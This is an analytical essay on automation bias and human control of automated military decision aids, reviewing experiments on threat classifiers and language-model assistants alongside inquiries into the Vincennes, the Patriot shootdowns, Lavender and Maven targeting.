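In *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), eighteen volunteers decided under time pressure which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. One automated aid only organised the relevant information, while three others recommended engagements. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

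Reliable advice made decisions faster. When the aids were 80% reliable, wrong outputs reduced accuracy more with the aids that recommended engagements than with the one that organised information. At 60% reliability, wrong outputs reduced accuracy with both kinds. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations to give operators information instead, or at least a way to inspect the raw data.

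A ranking can do more harm than the data behind it because it can hide a classifier's mistake. Suppose a classifier mistakes the light aircraft at the airfield for a cruise missile, giving it a rating of 0.79. An officer who sees "cruise missile" beside a speed of 50 metres per second has a good chance of noticing the mistake, because a cruise missile flies several times faster. If the officer sees only a track number and 0.79, finding the mistake would require opening the track and redoing a comparison that the machine appears to have finished already.

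This advantage depends on the information being right. If the radar reports the wrong speed, an officer who reasons carefully from it will still reach the wrong answer. That may be why the information aid lost its advantage at 60% reliability.

Later work mostly supports the finding. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled eighteen experiments in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. The losses were most serious once a machine moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

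Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) gave controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. They also felt more confident of managing without the aid when it was imperfect than when it was reliable, so they seem to have noticed that it was unreliable in general, which is evidently easier than noticing which of its outputs is wrong.

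### Aids that cannot recognise an enemy

Some aids are wrong in a predictable direction. A soldier's combat identification system sends a laser signal from the weapon, and a device on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the system reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friendly soldier whose device has failed.

How often "unknown" means "enemy" depends on facts the soldier can't see. Suppose a soldier meets equal numbers of enemies and friends, and no civilians. If a quarter of the friendly devices fail, 80% of the people who return no answer are enemies, so a soldier who shoots at every "unknown" is shooting at a friend a fifth of the time. If half fail, only 67% are enemies, and the soldier is shooting at a friend a third of the time.

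Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, tested whether people adjust to an automated aid's reliability. Twenty-four participants did a simulated identification task both with and without the aid. The researchers varied how reliable the aid was and told half of the participants its reliability.

To measure reliance, they used signal detection theory, which separates two parts of a decision. Sensitivity is how well a person tells enemies from friends. Response bias is how much evidence the person needs before shooting. The best threshold can be calculated:

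β = (chance of friend ÷ chance of enemy) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

The harm from a mistake includes the loss of whatever the person would have gained by deciding correctly. A person should shoot only if what they see is at least β times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend. If shooting a friend and failing to shoot an enemy are equally bad, β is 0.25 when 80% of the targets an aid labels "unknown" are enemies, and 0.5 when 67% are. If shooting a friend is eight times worse, the thresholds rise to 2 and 4. In both cases, the soldier should require evidence twice as strong when using the less reliable aid.

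Participants who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their thresholds more appropriately than those who had to estimate this themselves, which people found difficult. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but beliefs about its reliability did not correlate with reliance.

The improvement was in response bias, which is different from catching errors. A soldier who knows that a third of "unknown" replies come from friends can be more careful with all of them without being able to tell which ones come from friends.

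What people expect to see can also shift their threshold. In a related Canadian experiment, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village. They mistook friendly or neutral people for enemies slightly more often when the briefing described a general threat, although the difference was only marginally significant. A high threat rating could plausibly have a similar effect.

The Canadian programme behind this research had planned a test in a real field exercise. The team dropped it because exercises exist to train soldiers, and the organisers were reluctant to change them to suit a controlled experiment. Field tests of error detection are probably rare for the same reason.

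### Whether the operator can look again

Two experiments on decisions to shoot found very different levels of deference. In the first, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues briefly showed people images and asked whether each target was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and people could change their answers.

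When the robot disagreed, people reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The robot's advice was random, so its disagreement gave no information about whether a decision was right. Someone who is right 70% of the time on a first look would be right in only 30% of the cases where the robot disagreed if they switched every time. People also became more confident when the robot agreed with them.

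*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, found no such deference among 81 Australian officer cadets tested in August and September 2024. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon covering a reconnaissance team and watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, someone appeared carrying a weapon or a harmless object (a camera or a phone), and the cadet could shoot or hold fire. A text label on the image was right, wrong or absent. The researchers wrote the labels themselves to imitate the output of image-recognition software.

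The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 cadets who saw clear clips. This may have been because the objects were easy to see, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 more cadets. The labels again had no significant effect.

| Share of correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear clips | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred clips | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

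These figures probably cover both sets of clips, because they average to the accuracy for the two sets combined, although the researchers present them as results for one set.

The experiment was too small to rule out an effect that would matter in combat. The first group made about 216 decisions with each kind of label. Even if every decision were independent, the result would be compatible with correct labels being anywhere from about 5 percentage points worse than wrong ones to 11 percentage points better.

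The cadets did need help with one object, a camera with an unusual shape. In the study's statistical model, cadets who saw a person in military clothing with a wrong label were right 94% of the time if the person held a rifle but only 32% of the time if the person held the camera. In the blurred clips, the figures were 87% and 20%. The right response to the camera was to hold fire, so most cadets would have shot someone holding a camera. Correct labels did not significantly improve accuracy in these clips either.

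Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude instead that the cadets hesitated to shoot, citing accuracy in the clear clips of 96% for holding fire and 69% for shooting. Those percentages fit the rest of the data only if they are the shares of decisions to hold fire and decisions to shoot that were correct. On that reading, nearly a third of the cadets' shots in those clips were mistakes, and the problem was shooting too readily.

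The cadets' reported trust changed much more than their accuracy. Many said they stopped trusting later labels, including correct ones, after seeing the first wrong one. With blurred clips, 45% of responses to wrong labels described a negative effect on the decision, compared with 34% for clear clips. The cadets also remained highly confident in their wrong decisions.

The cadets were right to distrust and ignore the labels, because about half were wrong, and a label that is right half the time is useless for choosing between two answers. They might behave quite differently with a system that had been right the previous fifty times.

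The advice in the robot experiment was random and just as uninformative, but people followed it anyway. One likely reason is that they had seen the image only briefly and could not check it again when the robot disagreed, while the cadets could keep watching the person on the screen. The cadets also had military training, whereas the robot experiment did not use soldiers. If access to the evidence is the main reason, an operator with a live camera feed will resist a wrong label better than one who sees a radar track with a category beside it.

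Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Reliance on the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

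If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them defer more, and they might need much fuller training before they deferred less. This is only a possibility, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Their respondents were also members of the public answering a survey, with no other work to distract them.

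### A language model beside the map

In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) tested a working language-model assistant. Ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, protected a simulated site from threats such as intruders and attacks. They could send a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit or an emergency vehicle to investigate and deal with each threat.

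The assistant used three of OpenAI's models. One wrote an overall plan before the scenario began, and a faster one monitored the event log and suggested the next step within about ten seconds. A third answered typed questions. Each participant worked with and without the assistant, at two levels of demand. The easier scenarios had five threats, one after another, and the harder ones had fourteen, which could overlap.

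| Measure | Easier, no assistant | Easier, assistant | Harder, no assistant | Harder, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Average time to investigate | 41 s | 48 s | 73 s | 73 s |

In the harder scenario, participants investigated about nine of the fourteen threats with the assistant and about twelve without it, which was the only significant difference between the two conditions. They resolved the same share of threats either way, perhaps because they had only five units to send.

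Eye-tracking suggests the reason may be that the assistant drew participants' attention away from the map. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, and in the harder scenario their time looking at the map fell from 386 to 312 seconds. The assistant's output was dense text, so they had to read whole sentences to get a suggestion. This is a different problem from accepting bad advice, because even a sound suggestion can distract the operator from a new threat.

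Most of the suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, but some answers were false. The assistant invented a location for the main entrance and, when asked, said more armed units were available, although its instructions listed only one. Price and colleagues did not score the accuracy of the suggestions or record how often participants noticed a false one, so the trial provides no evidence on how well people detect errors.

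Trust ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether operators notice a wrong recommendation. Participants rated their trust in the assistant at 70 out of 100 after the easier scenario and 52.5 after the harder one, even though the software was the same in both. They may have judged the software by how well they were coping with the task.

The models in this trial (o1, o1-mini and GPT-4o) are now well behind the best available, and newer ones would probably make fewer false statements. The assistant had no data on where units and threats were, which limited its advice about what to do first. Even with a better model or better data, operators would still be distracted if they had to read paragraphs while new threats appeared.

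### Trials in which AI helped

German soldiers did considerably better with AI on a different task. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave soldiers 50 news articles and asked them to write answers for a commander about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. About a third of the articles were useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were irrelevant. Seven experienced analysts did the same work without a time limit, and their answers were the standard for judging the soldiers' answers.

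The soldiers had 30 minutes. Fourteen used a tool with a language model that answered questions and summarised articles, along with software that marked names, places and dates. The other fifteen had an ordinary keyword search. The group with AI scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for the other group. The AI group's estimates of how likely various statements were to be true were also closer to the experts'.

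These gains already account for any wrong answers the soldiers accepted, since a false statement would not have earned points. The trial therefore shows a net benefit for people under time pressure. It can't show how many errors the soldiers caught, because the researchers did not count the tool's mistakes.

Checking was easier in this task because the tool gave references to the full text with its answers, and the soldiers had to cite at least one article for each of their own. A comparable rule for a threat ranking would require the officer to name a cue that supports the engagement decision before approving it, but an officer with 40 seconds may not have time to do this.

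The soldiers did notice some conspicuous mistakes. The name-marking software sometimes labelled people as places, and three participants said they had meant to use it to find articles but stopped because of such errors. A reader can spot that kind of mistake without outside knowledge, but an operator has much less evidence of the error when software gives a distant aircraft a plausible but wrong classification.

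The benefit of AI was also largest for questions with short factual answers, such as how many people had been injured. Nitzl and colleagues found no significant benefit for questions that needed a longer argument or had less clear answers. Threat evaluation includes both kinds. Finding an aircraft's type or origin is similar to the factual questions, but inferring the pilot's intent from conflicting cues is closer to the second kind.

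The US Air Force has tested AI on a task closer to engagement. In its 2025 DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software proposed courses of action to battle managers. The Air Force reported that in the second experiment the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated thirty times as many options as teams working without it. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said that not all of the software's plans were completely viable.

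The speedup is large enough to be useful even if some of the plans are bad, as long as someone can tell which ones. Ten plans in ten seconds give a battle manager more choice, but if checking each plan takes thirty seconds, checking them all takes five minutes. The published counts of options and seconds don't show how often battle managers rejected the plans that would have failed.

### Showing soldiers how uncertain the machine is

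In principle, operators should be able to use a display of uncertainty to decide when to check a recommendation. Gardony, Whitig and Okano tested this in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (2024) with 36 active-duty US soldiers, 29 of whom were included in the analysis. In virtual reality, a figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to decide whether the camouflage pattern was friendly or enemy while watching nearby windows for a civilian. Some figures wore one pattern and others wore a blend of the two.

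In all three conditions, a box surrounded the figure. In two of them, the soldier also saw a simulated threat estimate from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly enemy), shown either as a bar or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second, and it became steadier and more accurate as the figure approached. A jumping display therefore meant that the estimate was uncertain. This technique presents uncertainty as a series of possible values, so that people don't have to interpret a statistical chart.

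The displays had little effect on errors overall, but they changed the kind of mistake soldiers made about distant figures wearing a single, unblended pattern.

| Share of "enemy" decisions that were wrong | Box only | Box and bar | Box and dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure starting at 50 m | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Figure starting at 75 m | 18% | 39% | 33% |

Without the estimate, soldiers were cautious about calling a figure an enemy, and they were wrong less often when they did so than when they called a figure friendly. Gardony and colleagues attribute this to training in avoiding friendly fire. With the estimate, the caution disappeared for distant figures. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people trust the machine more when they find it hard to see for themselves.

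In this simulation, soldiers who relied on the display for a distant figure were using it when its estimate was least accurate. They took 3.3 seconds to respond on average, and someone walking briskly covers only about six metres in that time, so the figure would still have been far away when they responded. Relying on the display would be reasonable if the machine could identify figures at that distance better than the soldier could. The mistakes that became more common were the ones that would lead soldiers to shoot a friend.

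The size of the increase is uncertain. The plausible ranges for wrong "enemy" decisions about distant figures overlap, at 6% to 34% with the box alone and 20% to 47% with the dots. A programming error also delayed responses to distant figures by about a second. Designers still have a reason to measure friendly-fire errors separately, because total accuracy hardly changed.

It may be a fault in this kind of display that a single number represents two kinds of uncertainty. A reading near 50 could mean that a figure's camouflage is ambiguous or that the system has hardly seen the figure. The jumping of the number was meant to distinguish the two cases, but a soldier who decides in three seconds may not watch it long enough to tell them apart.

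Other designs have done better. In another experiment with a simulated combat identification aid, the Canadian researchers compared ways of showing how reliable its feedback was. A symbol that visibly degraded as reliability fell helped people tell enemies from friends. People also relied on the aid more appropriately when identity and reliability were shown in the same symbol instead of in separate places.

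### Explanations and practice with errors

An explanation helps an operator catch a mistake only if it includes something the operator can check. If a system wrongly classifies an object as a cruise missile, the explanation "Ranked first because it is a cruise missile" just repeats the error. If the explanation also says that the classification came from the radar return and that the object is moving at 50 metres per second, the operator can notice that it is too slow to be a cruise missile.

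Explanations also help only if people read them. Price and colleagues' assistant gave reasons and detailed plans on request, but participants asked it only roughly one question of their own per scenario. They asked no more in the harder scenario, where a wrong suggestion would have been more difficult to spot without help. The researchers thought the task may have been too simple to justify more questions.

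*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of explanations on people who were classifying the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. These tasks are very different from air defence, but the result suggests that explanations should not be judged by how convincing operators find them.

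Training has somewhat better support. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses than the others did. The researchers concluded that this training reduces the risk of insufficient checking but may not be enough to prevent it. A person can also check the right data and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

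The Australian cadets saw many errors and mostly reacted by disregarding the labels altogether. Practice with failures probably has to show operators when the system fails, not just that it can. For a threat classifier, that might mean showing crews the ranges, weather and types of aircraft for which its labels are often wrong.

Experienced operators' trust is sometimes harder to change than experimenters expect. Researchers gave 22 operators of unmanned aircraft either a highly reliable or an unreliable version of an imaginary target identification system. The difference in trust was smaller than the researchers had predicted, and it depended on how tired the operators were. A display or training course that produces well-judged trust in a rested person may work less well at the end of a night shift.

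### Operators, realistic errors and consequences

The experiments differ in how closely they resemble an engagement, and the ones with the most realistic machine errors did not measure whether people caught those errors.

| Experiment | Participants | Source of the wrong outputs | Performance on wrong outputs measured separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated targeting (2007) | Laboratory volunteers | Scripted | Yes |
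| Robot's advice on killing (2024) | No military operators | Random | Yes |
| Labels on video clips (2024) | Officer cadets | Scripted, about half of the labels | Yes |
| Threat estimate in virtual reality (2024) | Active-duty soldiers | A program that added random error | No |
| Site protection (2025) | Company staff | A working language model | No |
| Intelligence analysis (2025) | Soldiers studying intelligence | A working language model and name-marking software | No |

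Scripted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. If an experimenter swaps the labels "rifle" and "camera" on a clear image, the error is obvious, whereas a trained classifier may fail mainly on images that people also find difficult.

The participants' decisions had no consequences outside the experiments. Gardony and colleagues awarded points, and Nitzl and colleagues raffled vouchers among those who took part. Real consequences could make operators check more carefully, or make frightened or exhausted operators more willing to let the machine decide. Some cadets said that knowing the AI's limits made them pay more attention to body language, which suggests a further possibility. Laboratory experiments can't settle which of these would dominate in combat.

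Researchers could run a more informative trial by giving trained operators a working classifier, replaying recorded tracks whose true identity is known, and scoring operators separately on the cases the classifier got wrong. If the classifier were right 95% of the time and thirty operators made forty decisions each, they would face about sixty errors in total, enough to estimate the share they caught to within about 13 percentage points, treating the cases as independent. Distinguishing a display that helps operators catch half of the errors from one that helps them catch 60% would require several hundred errors for each display, and therefore far more operators or much longer sessions than any of these experiments had.

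## Accident inquiries and reports from systems in use

In combat, trained people make errors that no experimenter planned, often while believing that their own lives are at risk. Investigators reconstruct these errors from recordings and testimony, and journalists from leaks. The best-documented cases come from air defence, where crews had a few minutes at most to decide. Reports on software that nominates targets for later attack are more recent and have much less public evidence behind them.

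### What the Vincennes crew saw and what they believed

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield. The ship shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system had recorded data that investigators could compare with the crew's testimony. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, found that the two differed on several of the cues that had made the aircraft look dangerous.

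| Cue | Aegis recordings | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed near the end | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Reply to the friend-or-foe challenge | A code type that civilian aircraft use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
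| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, about 3 miles from its centre | Suspiciously far from the centre line |

The recordings from the Vincennes suggest almost the reverse of automation bias, though the case sometimes appears in discussions of it. Aegis did not identify aircraft types. An operator labelled the airliner an F-14, and senior officers then believed their colleagues over the numbers on their own consoles. Fogarty concluded that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

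The F-14 label probably began with a quirk of the equipment. When the operator selected the airliner after take-off, the selection symbol followed the aircraft, but the zone from which the equipment received replies stayed over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code that led to the label. The main system never attached the code to the airliner's track. Fogarty recommended finding a way to make the reception zone follow the selected track.

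The consoles showed the correct altitude, but the large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show it in real time. To know whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare the number on a small text display with an earlier reading. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on shouted reports of a descent without checking the display in front of him. Interviews had shown that officers care about altitude. The accident suggests that they may also need to see whether it is rising or falling, and it gives some support to the Navy's untested guideline that a display should show a track's history.

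Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide. The first false report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning, but he received the reports of an attacking fighter as statements of fact.

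Investigators never settled why the crew reported a descent. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people convinced they faced an attack unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Participants in the Navy's later studies similarly explained away cues that conflicted with their first impression. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) reports an objection from Rogers, who quoted the medical team as calling it "highly implausible" that five or more people would misread their displays in the same way.

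Roberts also describes a rival theory, in which the computers swapped the airliner's track number with that of a US Navy attack aircraft that was descending. Fogarty's timeline gives this some support. The airliner's track number was 4474 before it changed to 4131, and about two minutes before the launch an operator who called up 4474 got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew reported. But Fogarty found that 4131 never belonged to two aircraft at once on the data link between ships. Fogarty noted that 7,800 feet was the airliner's true altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell. Some of the crew may have remembered a real altitude from after the hit, though this can't explain reports of a descent before the launch.

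Each theory implies a different remedy. If stress made the crew misread the altitude, a graph of altitude over time might have helped them see the error. If the track number had been reassigned to another aircraft, the graph would have shown that aircraft descending and made the mistake more convincing. In that case, the crew would have needed an alert that the number had been reassigned.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching and ignoring warnings. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

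The nearby frigate Sides tracked the same aircraft, but its captain judged it no threat because of where it would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals and past experience. He later recalled that the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Sides is the closest thing to a comparison group in any of these cases, but it was not in the gun battle, and the aircraft was flying past it and almost straight at the Vincennes.

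### Stark and the cost of waiting

The crew of another frigate, USS Stark, had made the opposite error a year earlier. On 17 May 1987 they knew that an Iraqi jet was approaching but did not treat it as an attacker. The jet fired two missiles, killing 37 sailors.

The first error contributed to the second. After Stark, the US revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at, and Fogarty lists Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision. In signal detection terms, this lowered the threshold for firing, which reduces missed attacks but leads to more firing on harmless aircraft. Reducing both errors requires a better ability to tell attackers from harmless aircraft, which is the main argument for improving the display.

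The likelihood of an attack was also hard to estimate. More than 1,000 civilian flights crossed the Gulf each week, and the last confirmed Iranian air force attack on a ship had been five months earlier, so an aircraft chosen at random was almost certainly harmless. But this aircraft had left a partly military airfield during a battle, 27 minutes behind schedule, and had not answered repeated warnings. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency. A designer trying to turn these facts into a probability would have had few comparable cases to learn from.

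A ranking can't include a threat that the sensors never detected. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. The Army's inquiry found that the drone had gone undetected, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system, automated much more of the decision-making than Aegis had on the Vincennes. Its software classified tracks and recommended engagements, and in automatic mode it could fire unless the crew intervened.

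On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, found that the Patriot's software had compared the Tornado's flight path with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were broad enough for a descending aircraft to meet. The Tornado did not reply to the friend-or-foe challenge, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew therefore saw an alert for a missile heading towards their own position, had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

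The board found that the crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms. The battery also lacked its normal communications links, so the crew had little view of the wider air traffic. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when it changed course, but the wrong label made waiting look especially dangerous. Such a label affects how much time a crew thinks it has, as well as a track's rank.

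On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) reports that the missile track was false, and that an officer responded by ordering the launchers to be made ready but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew had exercised some control, but they misunderstood what their action would do.

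The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in the war, so 18% of its engagements were against friendly aircraft. The board also noted that the coalition had flown about 41,000 flights and fielded some 60 Patriot fire units, which gave the system very many chances to make a mistake. The error rate can therefore be very low per track but high per engagement. A commander deciding whether to let aircraft fly near a battery might care most about the rate per track, but an operator looking at a recommendation to fire needs to know the rate per engagement.

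The board described the operating procedures as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for decades and studied the shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that automation had turned the crew from controllers into supervisors without preparing them for the new job. An Army general who asked for the shootdown study described that job as almost a full day of boredom followed by a minute of panic. A supervisor has to stay alert through long quiet periods, notice when the machine has misclassified something, and take over with only seconds to act. Supervision still looks easier than control because there is usually nothing to do.

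Hawley recommends that the Army reconsider which functions to automate and train crews until they understand when the system is likely to be wrong. Routine drills can teach a crew to follow a procedure quickly, but the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado needed to recognise that the procedure didn't fit the situation. The training recommendation agrees with the laboratory finding that people check an aid more after experiencing its failures, though Hawley is asking for far more training than any experiment has provided.

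### Does air defence show human control eroding?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that these accidents are part of a wider change, in which decades of automation in air defence have left operators with formal authority over engagements but less able to use it. Operators often don't understand how the system reaches its output, lack an independent picture of the situation, and have too little time to question what they see. Bode and Watts add that states now treat this reduced role as normal. The practice may therefore set a standard for acceptable human control before governments agree on one in a treaty.

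Defenders reply that these systems exist because unaided crews are too slow. A ship under attack from several sea-skimming missiles may have well under a minute to respond, and a captain who checked each one could lose the ship. Automatic defences also work within limits that people set beforehand. A commentary in War on the Rocks makes this point. It calls automated air defence the closest precedent for AI in targeting, but stresses that such defence operates only in a narrow range of situations.

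This reply is strong for the attacks it describes but weaker for the Patriot cases, because Iraq's air force did not fly during the 2003 invasion and the battery that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, enough time to wait for the aircraft to change course. Speed justified giving Patriot an automatic mode against ballistic missiles, but that doesn't mean crews needed to trust the system as much when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

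Bode and Watts draw heavily on failures, which weakens their evidence. To show that automation has eroded control, one would want to compare how often crews caught mistakes before and after it was introduced, but nobody has published those figures. One of their cases, the Vincennes, also only partly fits their argument. Rogers had little time and a poor understanding of the situation, as they say, but the people around him had introduced the crucial errors. The accidents do establish the narrower claim that a person's power to approve or refuse an engagement can fail to stop a mistake.

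### Lavender and the 20-second review

Analysts who nominate targets in advance may not get the extra time they should have. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli military system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it used data about known militants to score people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. By this account, Lavender produced a learned ranking, though of people rather than radar tracks. At its peak, early in the war that began in October 2023, it reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

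One officer said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target at that stage, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred people, found Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then approved its wide use. If the same error rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were not militants. Checking a person's sex would have caught very few of these errors, because most of the people wrongly marked were presumably men.

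At 20 seconds each, one analyst could review the entire list in about 206 hours, or five ordinary working weeks. The short time spent on each person helps explain both why such a review appeals to an army in a hurry and why it can contribute little. The officers also said that the number of people marked depended on where commanders set the cut-off score. A lower cut-off would have made more people liable to attack, including people whose classification was less certain, whereas in air defence a longer list mainly takes more time to read.

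The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law.

The two sides agree that software gave analysts information about individuals. They disagree about whether it scored people and how carefully the analysts checked. The Guardian later reported on footage of a 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence official described using machine learning to find unknown members of a group from known ones. The footage makes it more plausible that the military had such a tool, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a review in Gaza. The 20-second figure is one person's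 recollection, and no log of review times is public.

### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to plan and coordinate operations. During the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven ran Anthropic's Claude model and helped generate and prioritise targets, according to War on the Rocks. The fullest account of its use is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted the operation's aims. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes.

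None of these accounts gives the cues or weights used to order Maven's targets, or shows whether written rules, a trained model or a member of staff produced the final order. Public information is therefore insufficient to classify Maven's list as a rule-based or a learned ranking.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which War on the Rocks calculates as roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) cites a US and Israeli claim of 4,000 targets in four days, the same average pace. The 86 seconds is the average time between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a target. Fifty reviewers working in parallel throughout the day could have given every target 72 minutes each. Staff could also have reviewed many of the first day's targets before the war started. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers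 or the time they spent, and both are needed to know how much scrutiny each target received.

Officials say that people made the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final choice of what to strike and when. Intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders traditionally take part in these decisions, and Bloomberg's sources said Maven was used between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. Even if true, Cooper's statement doesn't show how much the reviewers knew about a target by the time it reached them. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, warning that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

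### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school* (2026) reports at least 175 dead. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) cites Iranian claims of 168 to 180 deaths, which nobody outside Iran's government had confirmed at the time. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) reports that more than 100 schoolchildren died, in an investigation that drew on its own list of named victims.

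The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March but has not published its findings. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that investigators had preliminarily found the US responsible, and that the strike relied on outdated targeting data. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to delay publication until after the US elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. By late November the US had not given a cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

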